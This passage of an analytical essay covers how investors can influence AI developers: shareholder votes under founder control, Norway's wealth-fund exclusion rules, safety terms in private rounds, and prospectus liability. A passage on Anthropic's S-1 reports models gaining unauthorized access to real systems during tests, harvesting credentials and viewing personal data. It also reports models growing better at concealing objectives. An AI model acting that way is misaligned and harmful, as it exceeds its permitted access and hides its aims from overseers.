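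| Data-sourcing proposal, 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Reported support | 12.3% | 10.2% |
| Founders' share of all votes | 52.9% | 60.8% |
| Support among other holders, at 100% turnout | 26% | 26% |
| Support among other voters, at 87% turnout | 31% | 34% |

The estimates depend on the assumption that the founders cast all their votes against the proposal. This is almost certain at Alphabet, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin each hold more votes than the proposal received in total, and the board they sit on recommended voting against it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that every other Class B holder also voted against, which gives 37.6%. That figure is better read as an upper limit, since some of those holders may have supported the proposal or not voted.

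Excluding the founders' votes also largely removes the differences between companies in the climate results. Requests about data centers and climate targets won 18.4% at Amazon but only about 7% at Alphabet and Meta. Amazon has a single class of shares, so its result needs no correction. At 87% turnout, support among shareholders other than the founders comes to about 19% at Alphabet and 23% at Meta.

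Founder control also makes it harder to resubmit a proposal. To reach the 15% needed after a second vote, a proposal must win about 38% of the non-founder vote at Alphabet and about half at Meta. To reach 25%, it must win about 64% at Alphabet and more than 80% at Meta. The data-sourcing proposal has been voted on twice at each company and fell short of 15% at both. Either company could therefore exclude it in 2027, although it won about a third of the non-founder vote.

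Proposals to give every share one vote won 31.2% of the vote at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta in 2026. Even assuming full turnout, about two-thirds of outside shareholders' votes were in favor.

### Alphabet's Proposal 11

The AI proposal with the most prominent backing in 2026 concerned governments' use of Google's cloud and AI services. Zevin Asset Management (2026) asked shareholders to vote for a report on gaps in Alphabet's policies, controls and oversight for customer and user data that passes through Google Services and Google Cloud. The report would cover whether those gaps could help governments with surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting.

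*World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) described the campaign the day before the vote. Zevin led a coalition of more than 40 investors who together managed $1.15 trillion. The proposal cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. The investors were also worried because Alphabet had revised its AI principles in 2025, dropping its pledge to avoid weapons and certain kinds of surveillance and promising instead to develop AI responsibly and within the law.

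Marcela Pinilla, Zevin's director of sustainable investing, wanted to know whether Google can see how governments use its tools once they have access, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. The same problem arises in frontier safety, where a developer that promises safeguards against misuse has to be able to detect it, whether the customer is a government or a criminal. This is difficult for a cloud provider that promises its customers privacy, because that promise limits how much of their activity it can see.

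Members of the coalition also gave financial reasons. Kamil Zabielski of Storebrand Asset Management said failures could have legal, regulatory and reputational consequences that reduce long-term shareholder value. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, a Muslim faith-based firm, feared Alphabet would struggle to recruit because many students had pledged not to work there while it held such contracts.

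Norges Bank Investment Management then announced that it would vote for the proposal, against the board's recommendation. The decision fits the fund's published expectation that companies guard against foreseeable misuse of their products. The proposal's demand was also more specific than any in the fund's text on responsible AI. Pinilla said the announcement showed that the concern went beyond "Zevin and a handful of investors".

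Alphabet replied that it already had a robust, multilayered framework for protecting data and that its disclosures gave shareholders enough transparency. This reply addressed policy, but Pinilla had asked what the company can observe and what it would do, which a general framework may not cover. The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an investment adviser that follows Jewish values, urged shareholders to vote against the proposal, arguing that its focus on Project Nimbus singled out Israel.

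The proposal lost on June 5 with 6.01% of the vote (744 million votes in favor and 11.59 billion against). If Page and Brin cast all their votes against it, about 15% of the other votes were in favor. That is half the support the data-sourcing proposal received, and that proposal had no comparable coalition behind it.

The coalition's members directly held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, only 0.05% of a company worth roughly $4.4 trillion. That is about 6 million shares, so other investors supplied at least 99% of the votes in favor. If the Norwegian fund held its usual 1.5% of the Class A shares, it contributed about 87 million votes. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside holder, had about 355 million. A campaign that persuades many small ethical investors but no large index manager will therefore hardly change the count.

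A first-time proposal that wins 6% of the vote clears the 5% minimum and can be resubmitted, but the next campaign may have fewer ways to reach other shareholders. Zevin filed its appeal with the SEC as a notice of exempt solicitation, which lets a large shareholder make its case without collecting anyone's proxies. In September the SEC also proposed abolishing these notices, so future campaigners would have to publish their arguments elsewhere.

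### Why support has fallen

Founder control explains why support is low at Alphabet and Meta but not why it fell, since the founders already controlled both companies in 2024. It could explain part of the fall only if AI proposals had shifted from Amazon to Alphabet and Meta.

Weak drafting explains some of the low support. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. The proposal on Alphabet's audit committee won 3.7%, and the proposal for a workers' council at Amazon won almost nothing. Both dealt with how the board should organize itself, while most of the more popular proposals were requests for information.

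Average support for AI proposals probably fell between 2025 and 2026 mostly because investors faced more proposals they disliked. The four requests with results for both years averaged 12.7% in 2025 and 12.1% in 2026, a drop of about half a point, while the average for all AI proposals fell by 2.2 points. Without the three least popular proposals, the 2026 average would have been about 10%, slightly above the year before. There is therefore little sign that investors lost interest in AI in 2026.

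The larger fall, from 21.4% to 9.8%, came a year earlier. Average support for all environmental and social proposals in the United States also fell over the same period, from 15.5% to 10.6%, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, Mishra's summary of research by the proxy adviser ISS. Mishra suggests that some investors feared a political backlash, that better company disclosure had satisfied others, and that some proposals had become too prescriptive.

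Political pressure fits the timing of the 2025 drop in support fairly well. In February 2025, shortly before that year's main round of meetings, the SEC revised its guidance on when a large investor may use a short, simple form to report its stake. Investors who pressed company managers too hard risked losing that right, and many index fund managers changed how they dealt with companies, Zepralka and colleagues report. President Trump's executive order against proxy advisers came in December 2025, too late to have caused that year's drop. But support for environmental and social proposals had been declining since 2022, so politics can't be the whole explanation.

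Mishra finds that, excluding proposals from groups opposed to environmental and social policies, average support rose slightly despite the pressure, from 14.3% in 2025 to 15.2% in 2026. Investors also do not simply vote along political lines. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, filed the data-sourcing proposal, which won more support from outside shareholders than any other AI proposal.

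It is harder to believe that investors are satisfied with what they know. About a third of the other voters at Alphabet and Meta still wanted a report on training data a year after both boards had opposed one. There is no vote on safety testing from which to judge investors' views.

### What a defeated proposal can still change

Some proposals have an effect before the meeting, because a company that fears the vote may offer a shareholder part of what they want in return for withdrawing the proposal. In 2026, shareholders withdrew many proposals on plastic waste and biodiversity after such negotiations. Withdrawals of environmental and social proposals fell from 132 to 54 in a year, which Mishra attributes mostly to fewer filings, but also to companies that expected low support and saw less reason to bargain.

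Of the AI proposals at Alphabet, the one on the audit committee is the most likely to have changed something. In October 2025 the company created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which met only once that year, and the board cited it when opposing the proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with this change, but the dates make that doubtful. The deadline for 2026 proposals fell around the end of December, after the committee was created, so Alphabet may have acted for its own reasons.

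Supporters of the rule have stronger evidence on corporate governance. McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe that links passing a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in the share price beyond what the market would predict. He also points to proxy access, the right of shareholders to put their own director candidates on the company's ballot, which spread from six companies to about 800. The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on the benefits lost. The share-price research concerns proposals that passed, so it can't establish that an AI proposal with 12% support changes anything.

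A proposal on frontier safety could be useful even if it lost, because the board would probably answer it in writing, and the SEC's anti-fraud rule forbids materially false or misleading statements in proxy materials. For example, a shareholder could ask Alphabet to report each year on whether it had run every test its safety framework requires. If the board replied that existing disclosures covered this, investors could compare the reply with what staff had done. Investors seem to prefer proposals like this, which ask for information and leave the decision about releasing a model to managers.

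Investors who bought Anthropic shares when the company listed in November 2026 must hold at least $25,000 worth for a year before they can file a shareholder proposal under SEC Rule 14a-8. The 2028 annual meeting is therefore probably the first at which they could use the rule, if it still exists.

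## Excluding a company from a portfolio

An investor who cannot change a company through dialogue or votes can exclude it, which means choosing not to hold its securities because of its products or conduct. Some investors do this to avoid profiting from conduct they consider wrong, and they achieve that as soon as they sell. Others hope to make the company change, which is much harder to achieve by selling.

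### How a sale could affect a company

Selling shares to another investor takes no cash from the company, so any effect on the company has to be indirect. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) considers two possibilities. The new owner could press the company to behave better, or the sale could affect the company through its share price. The first is unlikely, since the seller probably cared more about the problem than the buyer does.

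If enough investors refuse to hold a company, the remaining investors must hold more of its shares than they would otherwise choose, which they will do only at a lower price. A buyer who pays less for the same future profits earns a higher return, so the company must offer a higher return whenever it raises money. This required return is its cost of capital. Projects that would have earned slightly more than the old cost of capital are no longer worth starting, so the company invests less.

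Less investment might lead an AI developer to build fewer data centers or do a smaller training run, but it would not by itself improve testing or security. Managers would have a reason to improve those only if they thought doing so would bring the investors back.

### The size of the effect

Slides that Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) presented under the same title give a formula for the effect. Suppose some investors refuse to hold certain shares. The gap between the required return on those shares and on all others then widens by approximately

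Δ = *M* × *V* × (γ ÷ (1 − γ)) × (1 − ρ²) × *s*

The table defines each symbol and compares Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate for all US companies outside an ethical share index with an example in which the Norwegian fund alone excludes one large technology company. In the example, the 1.5% is the fund's average stake in listed companies and the 6% is Berk and van Binsbergen's figure. The company's size, correlation and variance are illustrative.

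| Symbol | Meaning | Berk and van Binsbergen | One technology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | Extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over a safe asset | 6% | 6% |
| *V* | Excluded companies' share of the stock market's value | 27% | 5% |
| γ | Share of investors' wealth whose owners refuse to hold them | 2% | 1.5% |
| ρ | Correlation between returns on excluded shares and on other shares | 0.93 | 0.7 |
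| *s* | Variance of returns on excluded shares, divided by the variance of the market's | 1 | 4 |
| Δ | Increase in the gap between required returns | 0.44 basis points | 0.93 basis points |

The example works out as 0.06 × 0.05 × (0.015 ÷ 0.985) × (1 − 0.49) × 4, or about 0.000093, which is just under one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). If the company raised $10 billion for new data centers, it would have to earn about $930,000 more a year to satisfy its investors. A company is unlikely to change its safety practices to save that amount.

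The effect is small mainly because few investors take part and one large company's shares are easy to replace with others. The term γ ÷ (1 − γ) measures how much each remaining investor must absorb, and 1 − ρ² is the part of the risk that the rest of the market does not share. When the excluded shares and other shares move almost together, investors readily swap one for the other.

If investors holding a third of all wealth excluded the company, the increase in the example would be about 30 basis points, or $30 million a year on the same $10 billion. Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate rises to about 11 basis points when they use 33%, the highest industry figure for ethical investing. They think the effect would be significant only if investors holding more than 80% of the market took part.

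They also measured how share prices changed when companies joined or left the FTSE4Good US index, which selects companies on environmental and social criteria. Joining raised a company's share price by an estimated 0.24%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This supports the formula, although companies may respond to exclusion for reasons that don't appear in the share price, such as embarrassment or trouble recruiting.

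Berk and van Binsbergen suggest that investors who want change should buy more shares and vote them, or even acquire a majority stake. Founder control rules out acquiring a majority stake at Alphabet and Meta.

### Selling compared with voting

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling ("exit") with voting and engagement ("voice"). In its model, companies harm outsiders and some investors care about the social effects of their decisions. If most investors are even slightly socially responsible, voice produces the best outcome for society. Exit does so only if everyone is significantly socially responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voice, but neither generally produces the best outcome.

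Suppose a safeguard costs a company $100 million and prevents $1 billion of harm to outsiders. A shareholder who owns one millionth of the company and has the deciding vote can prevent that harm for $100, so even one who cares very little about strangers will probably vote for the safeguard. A shareholder who sells instead ends up with a less diversified portfolio, perhaps without changing what the company does.

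The argument for voice depends on investors being able to decide the matter by majority vote. Outside shareholders can't do that at Alphabet or Meta, and at other companies the vote is seldom binding. The model doesn't show that exit would work well at these companies either, since the formula for the cost of capital suggests that exit would have a tiny effect unless a large part of the market joined.

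Socially responsible investors also disagree about what is responsible. *Corporate Governance, the Depth of Altruism, and the Polyphony of Voice*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog reply to Broccardo and colleagues, refers to this variety of views in its title. For example, Zevin's coalition and JLens took opposite sides on Alphabet's Proposal 11. A vote can settle such a dispute without persuading the losing side that the outcome is responsible.

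### How Norway excluded companies before November 2025

Norway had one of the world's best-known exclusion systems, and other countries copied it. Parliament had unanimously given the Government Pension Fund Global two equally important ethical aims: to earn returns for current and future generations, and not to invest in companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. Selling a company's shares therefore served the second aim even if the company did not change its conduct.

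The Council on Ethics, an independent body with five members, investigated companies and recommended exclusion or observation. Observation was a public warning that the fund might exclude the company later. Norges Bank, the central bank, made the decision in each case. This process was separate from the fund's risk-based divestments.

From 2015 to 2025 the bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice and put another 23 under observation, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. The Council assessed more than 1,000 cases in that time and made its ethical judgments without regard to financial or political considerations. Both its recommendations and the bank's decisions were public, so anyone could see that the bank had put seven companies under observation when the Council had recommended excluding them.

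Companies that made certain products, such as tobacco or nuclear weapons, were excluded almost automatically. Excluding a company for its conduct required more judgment. The Council asked whether there was an unacceptable risk that the company would contribute to a serious violation, including by helping someone else commit one. It considered how serious and foreseeable the violation was, how closely the company was involved, and what the company had done to prevent it.

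### Why parliament suspended exclusions

In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, the US maker of construction machinery, on the Council's advice. The Israeli military had used Caterpillar's bulldozers in the Palestinian territories. The US government objected publicly in early September.

Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the same reasoning would soon apply to much larger companies. Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur, had reported in July that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet gave almost all of Israel's government access to their cloud and AI technologies. She wrote that this improved Israel's data processing, decision-making and surveillance. Stoltenberg said in The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* that the Council planned to look into these companies.

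The Council had not recommended selling any of the three. Stoltenberg argued that an independent body might do so under the existing rules, and that this would undermine the fund's purpose as a broad, diversified global investor. The seven largest US technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shareholdings. The fund also pays for about 27% of Norway's central government budget in 2026, according to the government's *Executive summary* of its white paper on the fund.

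On November 4, 2025, Norway's parliament voted to suspend the Council's recommendations and the bank's decisions on exclusion. The vote was 85 to 17, as reported in European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. The governing Labour Party had introduced the proposal the same day, without the usual committee stage or a public consultation, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. Labour needed the support of two large center-right opposition groups to pass it.

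### The temporary rules

The finance ministry repealed the old guidelines three days later. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep the old criteria but don't allow Norges Bank to exclude a company on ethical grounds. The Council still investigates companies and now informs the bank about any that might need engagement. The bank can then talk to the company, vote against its board or, within its ordinary investment mandate, sell the shares.

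The Council says it applies the same threshold as before, but it no longer publishes its assessments of risky companies. The public might therefore never find out if the Council now concluded that Microsoft contributed to serious violations.

The temporary rules allow no new exclusions on ethical grounds. Earlier exclusions remain in force, but the bank may lift them if the Council recommends it.

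The ministry also told the bank and the Council to exercise greater due diligence where conditions in a country could change quickly, as in a war. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision* (2025) gives the reasons for reviewing the rules, including complex supply chains and an increasingly blurred line between military and civilian technology. That line is especially hard to draw for cloud computing and AI, because a hospital and an army can use the same service.

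### What the expert committee proposed

On October 15, 2026, a committee of nine led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11. It proposed making exclusion possible again, but usually only after the bank had tried and failed to influence the company. According to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), published by NHH, the business school where one committee member teaches, the Council would remain independent and assess the risk of serious violations, but would no longer recommend a measure. Norges Bank would choose between engagement, exclusion and other options.

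According to Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, the committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases. It reasoned that extensive exclusions could limit the fund's investment opportunities and reduce its long-term return. Under the old rules, the ethical assessment was independent of such concerns.

Schjerva (2026) explained in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* that several of the proposals would be particularly useful to large US technology companies. The bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broad, global and diversified after an exclusion. The committee set no size threshold for this concern, so the bank would have wide discretion. The bank would also weigh the risk of political retaliation, which in the extreme could end the fund's access to a market. The committee used the US reaction to the Caterpillar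 sale as an example.

A proposal on generic products may matter even more for AI. Under it, a company would not normally be excluded for selling a generic product that a customer then used for gross violations. Much of what cloud providers sell is generic. If this rule had applied in 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could have argued that they sold Israel much the same computing services as they sold to other customers. The argument would be weaker for a system that a company had adapted for military use, because the Council has treated special adaptation to a conflict as a sign of closer involvement.

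The committee wanted the fund to keep publishing which companies it excludes and why. But *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) reports that the Council's advice to the bank would stay secret. Outsiders would then see the bank's reasons for excluding a small mining company but not its reasons for keeping a large technology company that the Council had found just as risky.

Press coverage focused on a different proposal, which would let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France.

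### Critics, supporters and the government

Arild Hermstad, then leader of Norway's Greens, said of the 2025 suspension that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want". Schjerva similarly criticized the effect of the committee's report as "too big to exclude". He argued that a company's market power, which makes it important to hold the company accountable, could become the reason for not doing so. Companies from powerful states would gain a protection that companies from small countries lack, and a credible threat from Washington might be enough to secure it, even if never carried out.

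Martin Sandbu, a Norwegian commentator at the Financial Times, said the plan would invite more pressure on the Norwegian authorities from political interests at home and abroad. The objection is serious because one purpose of the reform was to protect the fund from political conflict. Under the old rules, ministers could tell a foreign government that an independent council had judged the company on ethics alone, which they could not say if the bank's own rules required it to consider retaliation.

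Supporters think the old system was too risky. IPE reported that leading Norwegian academics welcomed the suspension because they saw large, "arbitrary" exclusions as a threat to the fund's successful model of closely tracking its index. Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party said the fund should secure the welfare of children and grandchildren, not serve as a foreign policy tool. The Conservatives called the committee's report a good starting point, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

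The government has not yet adopted the proposals. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the report would go out for consultation, and the government would then form its own view and make a proposal. His minority government relies on the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, and both parties criticized the report. Stoltenberg has told LO, Norway's main trade union confederation, that the framework from 2027 should build on the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights.

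### Why index investors struggle to exclude the largest companies

An index investor holds shares roughly in proportion to companies' market value, so excluding a small company hardly affects the investor's returns. Excluding the seven largest US technology companies could affect returns much more.

If a fund sells companies that make up a fraction *w* of its index and spreads the money across the rest, its return falls short of the index's by *w* × (*a* − *b*), where *a* is the return on the excluded shares and *b* the return on the others. Suppose the fund excluded all seven, with a combined weight of 15%, and they rose by 25% in a year when other shares rose by 5%. The fund would trail its index by 3 percentage points, or $30 billion for every $1 trillion in shares. If the seven fell while other shares rose, it would beat the index. Stoltenberg therefore had good reason to expect much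 larger swings relative to the index, but not necessarily lower returns in the long run.

Excluding a single company with a weight of 3% would reduce the fund's return by only 0.6 points, given the same difference in returns. But large technology companies sell similar services to the same customers, so a consistent ethical rule tends to apply to several of them at once. A rule on AI safety would also apply to several companies if most developers shared a weakness, such as poor protection of model weights.

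The investor also takes on far more risk than it imposes on the company. In the earlier example, the Norwegian fund's exclusion raised one company's required return by less than a basis point. A sensible finance minister might therefore prefer engagement even without pressure from Washington. But engagement also becomes weaker once a company knows that excluding it would be too risky for the investor.

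Public observation would be a useful compromise. The fund could put a technology company on its watch list, publish the Council's reasons and keep the shares, without affecting the fund's returns. Tollersrud notes that such a listing can be a heavy burden for a company, and the committee wanted the bank to communicate it very carefully. A published warning would be more credible if the fund stated what the company had to fix and by when.

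### Exclusion over AI conduct

The Norwegian fund came close to considering exclusions over AI in 2025, but the dispute was about who used the technology and for what. The Council's review of 2015 to 2025 describes cases about surveillance technology that enabled serious abuses and about violence resulting from online hate speech, but none about how a company tested an AI model, secured its weights or decided to release it.

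The old criteria might have covered such conduct, because they included "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms" and a company could contribute to a violation by failing to act. In the earlier example of thieves who copy a poorly protected model and attack hospitals, the Council could have asked whether the attack was foreseeable and what the developer had done to prevent it. It would probably have looked beyond the published framework, because it has found that companies do not always put their strategies into practice. In other cases it has asked companies for risk assessments, whistleblowing reports and evidence that they had carried out their plans.

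Under the committee's proposals, the developer could reply that a general-purpose model is a generic product and that the attackers were responsible for its misuse. But the rule on generic products concerns customers, not people who steal the model. A developer that protected its model poorly would also be at fault itself, whatever the attackers did afterwards. The Norwegian government could state in the new guidelines that the exception for generic products does not cover a company's own negligence.

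## Checking a developer before buying its shares

An investor has more bargaining power before buying shares than afterwards, because the company still wants the money. In a private funding round, the investor negotiates a contract with the developer and can ask for almost anything. In an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public, thousands of investors buy on the same terms and rely on securities law to have the company's statements checked.

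### What an investor can ask for in a private round

Venture capital lawyers use a fairly standard set of rights. Nobody designed them for AI safety, but an investor could adapt each of them.

| Right | What the investor usually gets | A possible safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | Written statements of fact about the company, with a claim for damages if they are false | A statement that the company has run every test in its safety framework |
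| Information rights | Regular accounts, budgets and meetings with managers | Unpublished test results and incident reports |
| Board seat or observer | A director's vote, or a place at board meetings without a vote | A director who hears about disputed releases |
| Veto | The power to block certain acts, such as a sale of the company | The power to block a weaker safety framework |
| Staged payments | The right to withhold later installments until the company reaches a milestone | An installment that falls due only after an outside audit |

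Representations would be the easiest to adapt, because someone at the company has to check the facts before signing. Staged payments would be more powerful, since an investor who still holds half the money can withhold it instead of suing. Vetoes could backfire because investors usually earn their return sooner if the company releases a model. A fund with a broad veto over the safety framework could use it to block stricter rules.

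The larger obstacle is competition among investors to get into these rounds. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed for its IPO and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company with that much cash can easily turn away an investor who asks for unusual terms.

### Safety terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

No investor in any of these companies is publicly known to have made its funding conditional on a capability test, a safety framework or a rule for halting a release. Such terms may exist, since most investment contracts are confidential.

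Investors in OpenAI have set conditions on matters other than safety. When SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it kept the right to cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October. It wanted to restructure anyway, but it was evidently willing to accept a condition on a very large investment. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had a clause on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. The clause dealt with Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI built such AI and did not set a safety standard.

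Investors have also influenced OpenAI without holding a seat on its board. The board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. Even so, a director at any developer could reasonably expect investors to resist a safety decision that threatened the company's value.

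The clearest publicly known power to halt a release at OpenAI came from its memorandum with California's attorney general. OpenAI agreed that the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit foundation could stop a release even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds. California had not invested in the company, and the investors who had put in billions are not known to have asked for anything similar.

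Some of Anthropic's largest backers accepted non-voting shares. Strategic business partners are the main holders of these Class N shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of it payable only when Anthropic reaches milestones. Frontier AI investors therefore already use staged payments, though Amazon's milestones were reportedly commercial. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on AI risk, led an early round in 2021, but any safety terms he may have asked for are not public.

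Even less is known about xAI. By May 2024 it had given up its legal status as a benefit corporation, which had obliged it to consider the public interest. It announced a $6 billion funding round the same month, and there is no sign that investors objected. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral have also raised large sums, and no safety terms are public for any of them.

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, gave the company a governance score of 8.0 and expected the final score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5. The open questions were mostly about control, such as whether the founders would hold dual-class shares, and an investor could answer all of them without learning how Anthropic tests its models.

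### How section 11 makes underwriters check a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the US public must file a registration statement with the SEC. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances, managers and risks. Its "risk factors" section must cover the material reasons the investment is speculative or risky.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the statement, and the underwriters. They can also sue experts such as auditors, but only over the parts those experts certified.

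The company has almost no defense if a material statement was false. The other defendants can use the due diligence defense. An underwriter must prove that it made a reasonable investigation and then believed, on reasonable grounds, that the statements were true and complete. It must take as much care as a prudent person would in managing their own property. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York held that underwriters could not simply accept managers' answers when they had ways to check them. For audited accounts and other parts that an expert has certified, the underwriter only needs to have had no reasonable grounds for doubt.

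A bank preparing an AI developer's offering could interview the head of safety testing, compare the tests in the safety framework with records of the tests staff ran, and read the company's incident reports. Banks normally keep their due diligence files private unless a lawsuit forces disclosure, so outsiders can't tell how much of this Anthropic's underwriters did.

Damages depend on the share price. Suppose an investor bought 100 Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83, and the price had fallen to $60 by the time the investor sued over a false statement. The claim would start at $2,300. If the defendants proved that $8 of the fall came from a general drop in technology shares, the claim would be reduced to $1,500. An investor who paid $111.50 on the first morning of trading would also have to calculate the loss from $83, because the law doesn't count any amount paid above the offer price.

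Investors in a private round have no claim under section 11. They can sue for breach of contract or fraud, but to win a federal securities fraud case they must generally prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

### Why an accurate prospectus can describe unsafe conduct

In the earlier example, a developer's managers left off some of the security controls it had promised, and thieves copied its best model as a result. If the company states in its prospectus that the controls are working, it is liable to buyers whose shares lose value as a result, and so are underwriters who failed to investigate properly. If the company instead admits in the prospectus that several controls are off and that thieves could take the model, buyers probably have no claim when the theft happens. The hospitals that the thieves attack have no claim under section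 11 in either case, because they bought no shares.

The SEC doesn't judge safety. The first page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard notice that the agency has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. The SEC can stop an offering for false or incomplete disclosure, but not because the company makes a dangerous product.

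A long list of warnings can protect a developer from lawsuits without making its models any safer. But the law discourages some kinds of evasion. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed part of a fraud case against Alphabet to continue because investors plausibly argued that the company had described a privacy failure as only a possibility after discovering a real one. In *Omnicare* (2015), a section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it reached it. A developer that tells investors it believes its safeguards are effective should therefore have done some testing.

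Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calls for a second prospectus covering the risks to people other than investors. Section 11 could also do more for safety without any new law. An outside evaluator could agree to be named in a prospectus as an expert, which would make it liable for material errors in its part, as an auditor is for the accounts. Many evaluators would probably refuse, or charge a great deal for taking the risk, but investors would have a safety report from an evaluator they could sue.

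### Anthropic's risk factors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. The risk factors took up about a third of the document and ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the warnings most directly about safety. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that highly autonomous systems might cause large-scale harm without human intervention. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so misbehavior by the model could corrupt that work or the training of later models. Models have also become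 better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well they follow their developers' intentions. After a catastrophe, the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses.

The company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reported that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. This passage is more useful for due diligence than the warnings about humanity, because an underwriter can check it against logs and ask what the company changed afterwards.

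Mills called the filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Mills is right about the incidents, which few companies would want to describe in a sales document. But Mowshowitz has a point about existential risk, since a general warning gives buyers no idea how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. It is hard to see how an investor would use that number in a valuation, because not buying the shares wouldn't protect them from such a loss.

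Anthropic amended the filing several times before the sale. The November 2 amendment added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

A further amendment, on November 10, concerned Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than what it had observed from current models.

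Buyers learned this eight days before Anthropic set the price. Under section 11, the statement only had to be accurate and complete. A buyer concerned about safety would also want to know which safeguards the threshold triggered, whether they were ready, and who had checked them. The same acceleration is central to the company's business plan. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic intends to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

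### Who controls Anthropic and who can delay a release

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company divides control among several classes of shares.

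| Holder | Share class | Votes on general matters | Choice of directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven founders, through a jointly owned company | F | 50.1% | Enough votes to choose three of seven |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | None | Four of seven |
| Public and other ordinary investors | A | One per share, within the other 49.9% | Can vote on the founders' three, but cannot outvote them |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Only on certain limited matters | No general vote |
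| Strategic business partners | N | None, except where the law requires | None |

Because the founders hold a majority of the votes, shareholder proposals cannot pass without their support, as at Alphabet and Meta. The founders of those companies also choose most of the board, but here the Long-Term Benefit Trust does, and its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company.

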